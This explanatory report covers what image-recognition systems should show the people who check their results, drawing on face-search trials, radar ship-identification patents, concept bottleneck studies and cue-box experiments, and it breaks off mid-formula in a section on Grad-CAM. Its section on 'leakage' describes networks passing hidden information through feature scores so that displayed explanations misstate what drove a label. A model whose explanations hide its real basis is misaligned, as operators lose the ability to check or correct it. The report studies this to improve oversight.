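# What an image-recognition system should show the person who checks its results

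## What a recognition result contains and what it means to check it

An image-recognition system is software that takes a picture and reports what or whom it shows. Navies use them to identify ships in radar images, police forces to search stored records for a face or fingerprint, and hospitals to sort medical scans. A person usually has to accept the software's answer, reject it or leave the matter undecided. In this report, "operator" means the person who makes that decision, whether a radar operator, fingerprint examiner, police reviewer or doctor. How well operators do this depends partly on what the screen shows them besides the answer.

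A recognition result can be just a list of names, ranks and scores. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which reports a large trial of face-search software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a sample screen of this kind. The operator submits a photograph of an unknown person and gets back a short table: Pat at rank 1 with a score of 3.142, Bob at rank 2 with 2.998, Ben at rank 3 with 1.602, and Zeke at rank 4 with 0.707. The table could look the same even if the photograph showed none of them. To check whether Pat is the right person, the operator needs more information, such as Pat's stored picture, a scar or the shape of an ear to compare, or some idea of how often a score near 3 belongs to the wrong person.

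In December 2023 a police investigator in Florida had less information than that table contains. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil-liberties organisation ACLU filed for Robert Dillon, a sheriff's sergeant told the investigator that a face search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that the searched picture was a phone photograph of a computer screen playing surveillance footage, with the face turned and partly in shadow. It also alleges that the sergeant did not pass on how many other candidates the search had returned, or their scores. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the scene and has a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that police arrested him in August 2024 and that the prosecutor later dropped the charges. These are one side's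 allegations, and they concern what the investigator heard. The sergeant may have seen more on his own screen.

### Classification and search

Recognition systems do one of two jobs, and each job leads to different errors. In classification, the system chooses one label from a fixed set. For example, a classifier with labels for ten types of ship gives each type a score and reports the type with the highest. A picture of an eleventh type still gets one of the ten labels, unless the designers gave the system a way to abstain.

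In a search, the system compares the picture, called the query image, with a reference set of stored, labelled images or descriptions. (Face-recognition papers call these the probe and the gallery; fingerprint examiners call their query image a latent mark.) The result is a list of candidates, usually in order of similarity. The right answer may be missing from the list because the person or object was never on file. NIST calls searches where this can happen open-set, and says almost all real applications are open-set. The exceptions it gives are a cruise ship with every passenger on file and the matching of dental records after an aircraft crash.

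The operator of a search system also has to decide whether any candidate is right. A list of fixed length does not help with this. NIST points out that such a list has a false positive rate of 100 per cent, because a search for someone who is not on file still returns candidates.

### From the picture to the ranked list

The software first finds the face, ship or fingerprint in the picture and brings it into a standard position. It then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the system's internal representation. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June, gives three names for this list: feature vector, embedding or template. The developer's neural network has learned which numbers to compute, and they seldom correspond to a feature that people have a name for. NIST describes the templates in its trial as opaque and proprietary data, from under 100 bytes to over four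 kilobytes.

In a search, the software next computes a similarity score between the query's template and each template in the reference set. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. In a classifier, the last layer of the network instead converts the representation into one number per label.

Two settings determine which matches the operator sees. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes them as the number of top matches to return and the threshold, which is the score a candidate must reach to be listed. An investigator with a crime-scene photograph usually wants a long list with no threshold and reviews it manually. A camera that scans a crowd for wanted people needs a high threshold, because its operators would otherwise get too many alerts to handle. POST, the UK Parliament's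 science and technology office, reports that some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard anything lower.

Raising the threshold removes right candidates as well as wrong ones. In NIST's trial, one Microsoft algorithm failed to put the right person first in 3.3 per cent of searches with uncontrolled photographs of the kind found on the internet. When the threshold was strict enough that only 1 in 100 searches for people not on file returned anyone, the algorithm missed the right person in 34.4 per cent of searches for people who were on file. The algorithms in that trial date from 2018 and newer ones do much better, but there is still a trade-off between returning wrong people and missing the right one.

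Engineers usually choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people or objects that score above it. The threshold score alone is a poor measure of strictness, because each developer uses its own scale. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to work out separate thresholds for each of four commercial face algorithms, using a common set of images, to make their settings equally strict.

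### Why a score of 85 is not an 85 per cent chance

Prosecutors in Jacksonville told Action News Jax that an 85 per cent face match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause against Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom they later cleared of the charges. Nothing in the calculation above supports reading "85 per cent" as the odds that the match was correct, though it is natural to read it that way.

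The scale of the scores is arbitrary. If engineers squared every score in a system that scores from 0 to 1, a score of 0.85 would become 0.72, but every candidate would keep its rank. If they also squared the threshold, every decision would stay the same. The chance that each candidate is the right person would not change either. The Metropolitan Police's live system is a practical example. At a threshold of 0.6, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5 per cent) were true, according to POST.

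The chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on something the two pictures do not contain, which is how likely that person was to be on file in the first place. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right person comes top with 85 or more in 90 per cent of searches for people on file, and that a wrong person does so in 5 per cent of searches for people who are not. If 500 of 1,000 searches are for people on file, 450 right and 25 wrong candidates reach 85, and such a candidate is right 95 per cent of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 are for people on file, 18 right and 49 wrong candidates reach it, and the figure is 27 per cent. The software and the score are identical in the two cases. (Large reference sets push the figure down further, since even a tiny false match rate multiplies over millions of comparisons.)

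What a score means also depends on the quality of the pictures and on the person's face. NIST notes that low scores come from poor pictures of the same face as well as from different faces, so a low score is weak evidence that two pictures show different people. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that error rates can vary by demographic group and from person to person, so a score of 85 may deserve more trust for one candidate than for another.

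A classifier's scores are easy to mistake for probabilities because designers usually rescale them to add up to 1. They should be treated as probabilities only if someone has checked, on pictures like those the operator will see, that, for example, about 85 in 100 results with a reported confidence of 85 per cent are right.

### What the screen can show

Besides the name or label, a system has five kinds of material to offer:

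- The query image itself. Seeing it at full size lets the operator decide whether it is fit for comparison at all. NIST allows the human reviewer three outcomes: same person, different people, or a picture of "no value". A photograph of a screen with half the face in shadow might well earn the last.
- Marked regions. A saliency map is an overlay on the image that marks the areas which, by some method's estimate, influenced the result.
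- Labelled features, meaning parts or properties with a name that a person can verify in the picture, such as a crane amidships or a scar on the forehead.
- Reference images. In a search these are the stored pictures of the candidates. A classifier can show its nearest neighbours, the labelled images whose internal representations lie closest to that of the query, or prototypes, which are learned examples or image parts that some models use for comparison.
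- Scores and ranks, with the number of candidates and the distance between the first and the rest.

According to the complaint, the Florida investigator received one score from the last item and no information about the others. He did have the surveillance pictures and Dillon's mugshot, and the complaint says he told Dillon on the telephone that he was convinced. Having the images does not guarantee a careful comparison, particularly after seeing a number like 93 per cent.

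### Faithful explanations and useful ones

The screen often shows marked regions, labelled features or reference images to explain the result. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the system's result, rather than merely looking plausible. One way to test this is to alter what the explanation names. If a map marks the crane as the reason for the label "cargo ship", painting out the crane should lower the score for that label. If the score doesn't change, the map was wrong about the system, even if a crane is a sensible sign of a cargo ship.

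An explanation can be faithful to what the software did without helping the operator find errors. A printout of the two templates and the arithmetic that compared them would be perfectly faithful, but no operator could use it. A map that correctly marks the eyes and nose as decisive can also fail to help. If the software relies on the eyes and nose in all its matches, correct and incorrect, the operator sees the same marks every time and can't tell from them whether a particular match is correct.

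An explanation can also be wrong about how the system produced its score and still help the person checking the result. For example, a note beside a face match might list "same jaw, same hairline, scar on the candidate only" as its grounds, when the software never took scars into account. The note is false as an account of the score, but it directs the operator to the forehead, where the mismatch is. Edakoth and colleagues observe that human reviewers can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore.

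A developer can establish faithfulness by experiments on the software alone, but has to test usefulness with operators. Those tests have to include wrong results, because the main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a system's result when it is wrong. A plain warning may not prevent it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which a fictitious algorithm labelled pairs of faces correctly in 60 per cent of trials and wrongly in 20 per cent, and left the rest unresolved. People did better with correct labels and worse with wrong ones, even though the experimenters had told them to ignore the labels.

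### Telling right from wrong, and merely saying yes more often

A result that the operator accepts is called a hit here if it is correct and a false alarm if it is wrong. The hit rate is the share of correct results that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong results that the operator accepts. Neither rate means much alone, since an operator who accepts every result has a perfect hit rate.

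Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, combines the two. It assumes that each pair of images produces in the operator an impression of similarity, stronger on average for correct results than for wrong ones, with a bell-shaped spread around each average. The operator accepts whenever the impression exceeds some private cut-off. Two numbers then describe the operator:

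d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell correct results from wrong ones. Response bias, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is negative when the person leans towards accepting results and positive when they lean towards refusing them.

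In a hypothetical trial, operators check 100 correct and 100 wrong results twice, once with the result alone and once with an explanation beside it.

| | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare result | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| With explanation | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The explanation has made the operators accept more results, both correct and incorrect. They tell right from wrong exactly as well as before, but they now accept half the errors, up from fewer than a third. A careless evaluation could easily report this as a success, even though the operators are there to catch errors and now catch fewer. If the system is right nine times in ten, as it may well be in daily use, the share of correct decisions rises from 69 to about 81 per cent, because accepting a result is usually the right decision.

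An experiment with real people found something similar, though it used bare labels instead of explanations. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports a paper survey in which 376 volunteers judged twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", supposedly the verdict of a computer or of another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest. Volunteers accepted 72 per cent of true pairs and 25 per cent of false ones when the label was "same person", and 66 per cent and 17 per cent when it was "different people". Response bias was 0.05 and 0.27 respectively. Sensitivity was 1.24 and 1.38, with overlapping margins of error, so the experiment found no reliable change in sensitivity, although it cannot exclude a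 small one. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human.

Howard and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as a refusal to accept, and a different rule would change both rates. They pooled the volunteers' answers because a person who sees only twelve pairs can easily have a rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite.

### Four positions on what to report

The proposal that gives the operator the most information is to report everything in named features, so that the operator can look for each one in the picture and object to any that is not there. A second is to mark where in the image the system found its evidence, on the view that the operator needs to know this most. A third is to show reference images beside the query and let the operator compare them. The last is to withhold all scores, ranks and labels until the operator has judged the images, so that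 they can't shift the operator's cut-off for accepting a result.

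## The case for a full report of image, named features and reference classes

Naval radar operators were identifying ships by named features before software could do it. *Automatic Recognition of ISAR Ship Images* (Musman, Kerr and Bachmann, 1996) describes how trained operators measured where the masts, cranes and steps in the superstructure lay between bow and stern, as percentages of the ship's length, and compared these positions with those on candidate classes. They also noted details such as whether a mast was a pole, a lattice or solid. As a final check, they compared the picture with a wire-frame model of a candidate ship, which a computer had turned to the same angle. An operator who worked this way could give reasons for calling a ship a frigate, and a colleague could look at the same picture and dispute the position of a mast. People who favour a full report want software to give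 the same kind of reasons.

The pictures come from inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR). An aircraft keeps its radar beam on a ship and sorts the echoes by distance and by the small frequency shifts that the ship's rolling and pitching cause. The top of a mast swings faster than the deck, so its echo shifts more and appears further from the deck in the picture. The operator sees a rough outline of the ship, and this outline can change noticeably within a second.

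### How the software arrives at "auxiliary"

US patent 11,756,287, *Systems and methods for feature extraction and artificial decision explainability* (2023), describes a system that automates much of this work and displays a report of its reasons. Pilcher, Harris and colleagues (2022) patented an earlier version under the same title for the defence company Raytheon.

The software first finds the bow and stern and measures the distance between them in the picture. This apparent length is usually too short, because the radar measures distance only along its line of sight. A ship that points at the aircraft shows its full length, while one lying broadside shows hardly any. To correct for this, the software needs the aspect angle, which is the angle between the line of sight and the ship's long axis:

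true length = apparent length / cos(aspect angle)

In the patent's example, a ship with an apparent length of 86 metres at an aspect angle of 55 degrees has a true length of 150 metres. The patent doesn't print the formula, but dividing the apparent length by the cosine of the aspect angle reproduces the figure, since 86 divided by 0.574 is about 150.

The calculated ship length depends heavily on the angle. The same 86 metres would give a length of 134 metres at 50 degrees and 172 metres at 60 degrees. The software estimates the angle from the picture or, if the aircraft has been tracking the ship, calculates it from the movements of both.

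The software then uses the true length to narrow the list of possible classes. It keeps only the reference classes whose length is within a preset percentage of the measured length, and the patent suggests values from 1 to 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, for a measured length of 150 metres, it keeps classes between 135 and 165 metres long. If the angle were wrong by five degrees in either direction, the software would discard a class that is actually 150 metres long, and no later step could restore it. The ship's location or the aircraft's mission can narrow the list further.

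Next, the software cuts segments out of the picture. The database divides each reference ship into up to ten sections and records the main feature expected in each, such as a gun, mast, funnel, superstructure, helipad or stretch of empty deck. The software needs only the sections that distinguish the remaining classes. In the patent's example, it tells an auxiliary (a supply or support ship) from a frigate or destroyer by looking for superstructure in the last 40 metres before the stern, masts amidships and a gun in the first 20 metres from the bow. The software sharpens each segment and decides whether the feature is present.

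A decision tree turns these findings into a class. In the patent's sample tree, if segment ×4 contains a crane, the ship is an auxiliary. If it contains a mast or superstructure, the software checks segment ×5. Another mast or superstructure there means a frigate, and an empty deck presumably means a destroyer, the only class left. The software builds several such trees and uses the one with the lowest misclassification cost.

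### Which errors the report can expose

The patent lists the parts the finished report may contain. In its example, the closest match is an auxiliary. The right-hand column below gives the error each part could help an operator notice.

| Part of the report | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The radar image | A picture too blurred or too oddly angled to support any decision |
| The feature used for narrowing, such as a length of 150 metres | A wrong length, if the operator has other information about the ship's size or course |
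| The cut-out segments, each marked "present" or "absent" | A missed feature, such as a visible crane marked "absent", or a smear that the software took for a crane |
| Pictures of the reference classes | A class missing from the database, if the ship looks like none of them |
| A table comparing the ship with each class, section by section | A match that depends on one section while the others disagree |
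| The closest match | On its own, none; beside the table, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the features |

The report can also include a drawing of the decision tree and a colour-coded table that compares the ship with others of one class, in order of length. In the table, expected features are green if present and yellow if absent.

The patent's report leaves out the aspect angle and the points that the software took for bow and stern, so an operator who sees "150 metres" can't tell whether a bad angle produced it. The report also shows pictures only of the classes that the software used. If the software has already excluded the right class because of a wrong length, the operator sees plausible ships of the wrong size. The angle and the number of excluded classes would fit on one line.

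The section-by-section table is the best protection against misidentifying something whose class is missing from the database. The system can always find a closest match, but the table shows how close that match is. If an operator sees that a supposed auxiliary agrees with the reference class in two sections and disagrees in three, they have a reason to leave the identification undecided.

The patent states that the system makes decisions easier to understand and raises accuracy, but it reports no trial with operators and no measurements of either effect.

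### Why operators might want reasons they can dispute

The strongest argument for a full report is that the operator can check each step against the picture. An operator who receives just "auxiliary, 0.85" can only accept or reject the whole result. With the full report, the operator can accept the length, reject the crane and see from the tree that without the crane the ship would be a frigate or a destroyer. A second operator can then settle the disagreement by looking at one segment.

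In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues make a related argument about aircraft in satellite pictures. They argue that an operator who has to verify a target knows about engines, wings and tail fins, and gets little from seeing which pixels mattered most, because someone still has to work out what those pixels show. They work for Raytheon companies, so they are not neutral about such systems.

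If a decision tree really selects the label, a drawing of the tree is a faithful explanation and also shows which finding would have changed the answer. A short tree also saves time, since an operator checking the patent's example has to look at no more than two of a possible ten segments. The operator can then use the remaining segments as a second check on the label.

In the patent's formal claims, the tree determines the class, but the description also allows a neural network to do so. If a network made the decision and the tree only illustrated it, operators would be checking reasoning that the software never used. A navy buying such a system could test for this by changing a feature on the tree's path and seeing whether the label changes accordingly.

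Trees also suit radar because they need few examples. *Superstructure scattering features and their application in high-resolution SAR ship classification* (2022) describes a small tree that separates three types of merchant ship by the bright lines their superstructures produce. The paper's reason for using a tree is that deep networks need many labelled pictures, and a ship's features vary with the radar, angle and setting. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues recommend combining features defined by people with features learned by networks in *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025).

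A tree cannot show how the software found a crane in the pixels. The patent allows several methods for that step, including neural networks, whose inner workings an operator can't follow. The operator therefore needs the cut-out segment, because looking at it is the only way to check the finding. Mistakes at this stage also add up. If each of the two findings on the way to "frigate" is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are right only 81 per cent of the time.

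### Building labelled features into a neural network

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that has to name its features before it can name the object. ("Concept" is the machine-learning term for a labelled feature.) Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea and gave it this name. The model has two parts:

features = g(image)

label = f(features)

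First, g turns the image into a score for each named feature, and then f turns those scores into a label. Because f never receives the image, all the information it uses has to pass through the features, which explains the term "bottleneck". Developers train the model on images annotated with the correct label and the correct value for each feature, but in use the model needs only the image.

An operator can overrule the software on a single feature and see what happens to the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f calculates the chance of an auxiliary from the scores for a crane and a gun:

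s = 3 × crane − 2 × gun − 1

chance of auxiliary = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The software gives the crane a score of 0.1 and the gun 0.2, so s is −1.1 and the chance of an auxiliary is 25 per cent. The operator sees a crane in the picture and changes its score to 1, which raises s to 1.6 and the chance to 83 per cent. The operator has corrected the result without knowing how the network processes pixels.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays. Their model scored ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. Naming the features did not make the model less accurate. Its typical error (root mean square error) was between 0.42 and 0.44 grades, depending on how they trained it, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. When they replaced the scores for two of the ten features with the true values, the error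 fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

This is a large improvement, but no radiologist took part in the experiment. The corrections came from the values already on file, which the experimenters treated as true, so every correction was right by definition. A person will overlook some wrong features and change some correct ones. Koh and colleagues say that proving a benefit for radiologists would require careful studies with people.

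The three bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network on photographs of 200 bird species, naming the wrong species in 20 to 24 per cent of pictures, compared with 17.5 per cent. They were more accurate than the ordinary network when the experimenters pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background during training, and the experimenters shuffled these for the test. The ordinary network then failed on 63 per cent of pictures and the bottleneck models on 48 to 50 per cent. A feature such as a red wing occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes a model less likely to identify the wing by its background.

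A developer might prefer to keep an existing network and extract labelled features from it afterwards. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the birds, the extracted features were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for features from a bottleneck. Features extracted this way also can't support corrections, because nobody knows how to change one feature inside a network that didn't learn it separately.

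### Information that leaks through the scores

A feature score can carry more information than its name suggests. Scores of 0.12 and 0.18 for "crane" both mean that the software has detected no crane. But if the network produces 0.12 for ships with one shape of hull and 0.18 for ships with another, the part that chooses the label can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. The screen then shows "crane: absent" even though the software is using the crane score as information about the hull. An operator who changes the score to 1 also erases that information, so the label may change for reasons unrelated to cranes.

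The method of training affects how easily this can happen. Developers can train the two parts separately, and then f learns from the true feature values and has no hidden differences to exploit. Or they can train both parts together, so that the network minimises

label error + λ × feature errors

where λ is the weight that the developers give to correct features. With a small λ, the network gains more from using the scores as a private code for the label than from getting the features right. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on this weight.

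Two of Koh and colleagues' results fit this account, though they don't prove that leakage was the cause. A knee model trained with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its feature scores with the true values. On the birds, the jointly trained model made fewer errors than the other two bottleneck models before any corrections, but it was the only one of the three that corrections didn't improve. The researchers suspect that this was partly because of how they entered the corrected values. A buyer who compared the three models only on accuracy before corrections would have chosen the one whose features were least useful for checking.

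The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Lockhart and colleagues reduce leakage by estimating the network's uncertainty about each feature. They run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much the scores vary. A simpler check is to round every score to 0 or 1. If accuracy falls sharply, the label depended on differences that the operator can't see.

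Developers may also be tempted to give the network a direct route from the image to the label, in case the list of features is incomplete. Koh and colleagues discuss this option and note that the direct route may also use the crane. In that case, deleting the crane from the list would not remove its influence on the label.

### Features that the picture hides

"Absent" can mean that the ship has no crane or that this picture doesn't show one. The difference matters a great deal in radar, where a mast that is obvious in one frame may be invisible in the next. In one sequence that Musman and colleagues present, a merchant ship appears upside down in side view, then mostly from above, then upright in side view within 3.7 seconds.

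The processing can hide features too. When Musman and colleagues removed the bright streaks that moving machinery and waves produce, they also made very thin upright structures fainter. They had to set a brightness limit to separate the ship from the background. A high limit kept the superstructure sharp but could cut off the faint ends of the ship, while a low one kept the ends but blurred the superstructure. So the setting that shows the features best may give the wrong length.

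They solved this by combining many frames. The software looked for features in each frame separately, kept only the frames with a good side view and accepted the features that repeatedly appeared in the same place. It used about 30 side views for a decision, and in one sequence only 40 of 99 frames qualified. The patent's sample report shows one picture and three segments. The patent does provide for quality checks, combining several images to sharpen a segment and giving each feature a probability instead of a yes or no. But the operator still can't tell from a low probability whether the crane is missing or only hidden.

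A third answer, "not visible", would be more honest, and the software could then work out the class both with and without the feature. In the invented example above, the chance of an auxiliary is 83 per cent with a crane and about 20 per cent without one, so the class is undecided if the operator can't see whether there is a crane. If the class were the same either way, the operator could ignore the question.

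Operators can also make mistakes. Someone who reads "crane: present" before looking at a smudge may be more likely to see a crane in it, much as fingerprint examiners sometimes change the features they have marked after seeing a candidate print. Cutting out a segment also directs attention to one part of the ship, an effect researchers have studied in cueing trials with radar operators.

### Wrong labels and written descriptions

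Bottleneck models learn features from labels that people provide, and these labels can be systematically wrong. The original feature labels for the bird photographs were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the pictures of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. A bird photographed from behind can therefore carry the label "striped breast". A model that learns from such labels may recognise a sparrow first and infer the striped breast from the species. The operator would then wrongly conclude that the model had identified the sparrow by its breast.

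A ship database has the same weakness if it lists features by class. A frigate that has lost its gun in a refit would not match the entry for its class. Musman and colleagues mention a less obvious mismatch between their database, which recorded features where a human interpreter would see them, and the software's slightly different measurements of the same features.

Good labels also take a lot of work to produce. The knee study needed ten feature values for each of more than 36,000 x-rays, although the bottleneck model could match the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training pictures. Stramandinoli and colleagues add that the people who choose the features may leave out an important one, and a list fixed in advance can't reveal what is missing.

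Some developers now use vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text, to supply the features. In one arrangement, the vision-language model proposes or labels features, and a bottleneck model learns from them. The features still determine the final label, but any labelling mistakes go into the training data. In another arrangement, the vision-language model describes a finished result, for example as "a cargo ship with a crane amidships and a raised bow". This reads more naturally than a list of scores, but nothing guarantees that the crane or the bow influenced the result, and the label stays the same if the operator deletes the crane from the description.

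The person checking could still use such a sentence as a list of things to look for. It would be easier to check if each phrase were linked to a region of the picture and the software could mark a feature as "not visible". Fluent wording adds a risk that the description includes features that ships of that type usually have but this picture doesn't show.

### Experiments with people

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first to have people do a task together with a concept bottleneck model. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin lesions, seven of which the model got right. The model showed scores for features such as "plaque" and "scale", which participants could change with sliders. In a second study, 104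 volunteers, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model.

People agreed with the software more often when they could see its features, but they did not become significantly more accurate, and some of their extra trust was misplaced. Only seven of the twelve skin experts changed any feature, and only 14 of their 93 changes altered the software's diagnosis. The expert study had no group that saw the diagnosis without the features, so it can't show what the features contributed.

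The larger experiments in Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, include this comparison. In one of them, 342 people with no special training each sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. One group had no help, a second saw the software's label, a third saw the label and six features such as "striped chest", and a fourth could also switch the features on and off. The software mislabelled two of each person's ten photographs. The experimenters had checked that all six features were clearly visible.

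| Help given | Correct answers, all photographs | When the software was right | When the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable features | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns, and rounding makes them uncertain by four or five percentage points. Both groups that saw features did significantly better overall than the group without help, but not significantly better than the label-only group. The label-only group did not do significantly better than the group without help.

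The last column, which covers the photographs that the software got wrong, matters most for catching errors. People without help seem to have done better on these photographs than people who saw the software's label, with or without features. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each person saw only two such photographs. Still, the table shows no evidence that the features helped people catch more errors than they did on their own.

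Calculated from these percentages, sensitivity (d') is between 1.1 and 1.2 both for people who saw the label alone and for people without help, counting how often the latter happened to agree with the label they couldn't see. It is about 1.3 with fixed features and 1.5 with editable ones. Response bias (c) is about −0.1 without help and between −0.5 and −0.6 in the other three groups, so the label mainly made people say yes more often. Editable features may also have helped them tell right labels from wrong ones, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

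The fixed list of features did better in a second experiment, which used e-mails instead of images. The 363 participants had to decide whether each message was fraudulent. When the software was wrong, those who saw features such as "time pressure" were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. The difference was only just significant.

In the sparrow experiment, participants who could edit the features changed 33 per cent of those the software had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. They mostly changed features that needed changing, but they left two out of three errors alone, even though the photographs were clear and there were only six features to check. Thirty of the 86 people in that group never changed a feature. The other 56 reached 86 per cent accuracy, significantly better than the label-only group, but they may have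 been more attentive to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that attentiveness fully explains the result, because leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference for the e-mails.

This weakens the argument that operators will check each step because they can. A naval operator has more training than these volunteers and more at stake, but worse pictures and less time. A ship report could require the operator to confirm or reject the one or two features that decided the class before entering an answer. Neither study tested this. Both used fixed lists of features, so their results don't apply to descriptions written by vision-language models.

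On one question, whether the software could do the task better than a novice, participants who edited features gave it a median rating of 4, compared with 5 from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues see this as a possible loss of trust. A little less trust may have been reasonable, since the software was wrong about one photograph in five and unaided novices were wrong about roughly one in four.

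## The case for marking the parts of the image that counted

Checking a list of named features takes work, and the volunteers in the sparrow experiment left two out of three of the software's wrong features uncorrected. Checking a mark on the picture takes less work because the operator is already looking at the picture.

Marking the image can also expose a fault that a list of features would miss. Suppose a hospital uses portable x-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and these machines print a label in the corner of each picture. Software trained on such pictures could learn to associate the label with serious disease. No radiologist would list "corner label" as a sign of disease, but a person checking the result would quickly notice a bright patch over the corner. Developers can also add these marks to an existing network without annotating features or retraining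 it.

### Cue boxes for radar operators

In the 1990s the US Air Force studied a simpler kind of mark, the cue box, which software draws around a possible target in a radar picture. Unlike a saliency map, which shows where the software found the evidence for a label, a cue box shows where it detected something. Despite this difference, the trials show how people respond to marks that are sometimes wrong.

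In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman asked twelve volunteers to find a Scud missile launcher in synthetic aperture radar pictures, which combine echoes received by a moving aircraft into a detailed view of the ground. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. Every picture showed the launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van on open ground, beside a line of trees or among scattered pines. Each volunteer saw the same 180 pictures twice, once plain and once with four white boxes where the software had detected possible targets.

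Volunteers found the launcher 79 per cent of the time both with and without the boxes, and took about as long either way. But with the boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. The rise was largest among the scattered pines, the hardest setting, where confidence went from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy stayed almost the same (63 per cent without boxes, 62 per cent with them).

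These averages combine pictures with good boxes and pictures with bad ones:

| Boxes in the picture | Launcher found | Time for a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 5.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| Four, all on background | 71% | 8.3 seconds | 3.9 |
| Four, including launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 |
| Four, including launcher, truck and van | 88% | 4.2 seconds | 4.7 |

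See and colleagues conclude that showing only wrong boxes is worse than showing no boxes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the first row covers all 180 pictures and each of the others only 60. The 60 pictures on which the software failed may also have been harder for people. Differences between the pictures certainly played some part, because on open ground volunteers found the launcher every time when all four boxes were wrong, but only 86 per cent of the time when all three vehicles had a box.

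Earlier trials that See and colleagues review found a clearer benefit from accurate boxes. In a 1986 trial by Jauer and colleagues, operators picked the right target with a probability of 0.67 when they had no help. The probability was also 0.67 with three false boxes in each picture, but 0.90 with one false box and 0.93 with no false boxes. Entin and colleagues (1996) used simulated scenes and software that marked 90 per cent of the targets. The marks improved detection even when it also marked 40 per cent of the harmless objects, though they helped more when it marked only 10 per cent.

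Operators also like cue boxes. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports questionnaires from four crew members of JSTARS, a US surveillance aircraft, after demonstration flights with sharper radar pictures and automatic recognition. The software put coloured boxes around suspected launchers, with labels such as "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised. All four found the boxes and labels useful, and they rated the boxes' effect on their awareness of the situation at 4.75 out of 5. Three wanted a confidence figure beside each box. The researchers did not measure whether the crew found more launchers or accepted fewer false ones, and the Air Force volunteers discussed earlier had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

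A radar operator has a large area to search, so cue boxes can save time. A doctor with one x-ray or a police reviewer with one face has much less to search, so a mark is useful to them mainly if it shows how the software reached its result.

### How Grad-CAM marks a region

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to draw a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across the picture. In the last filtering step, each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly its pattern appears at each position. In two well-known networks, these grids are 14 by 14 cells.

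The method starts from the score for one class, such as "auxiliary", before the network rescales its scores into probabilities. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is the amount by which the class score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight:

weight of map k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A

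Here y is the class score, A is the number in one cell of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells over which the sum runs. A large positive weight means that the pattern counts in favour of the class. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

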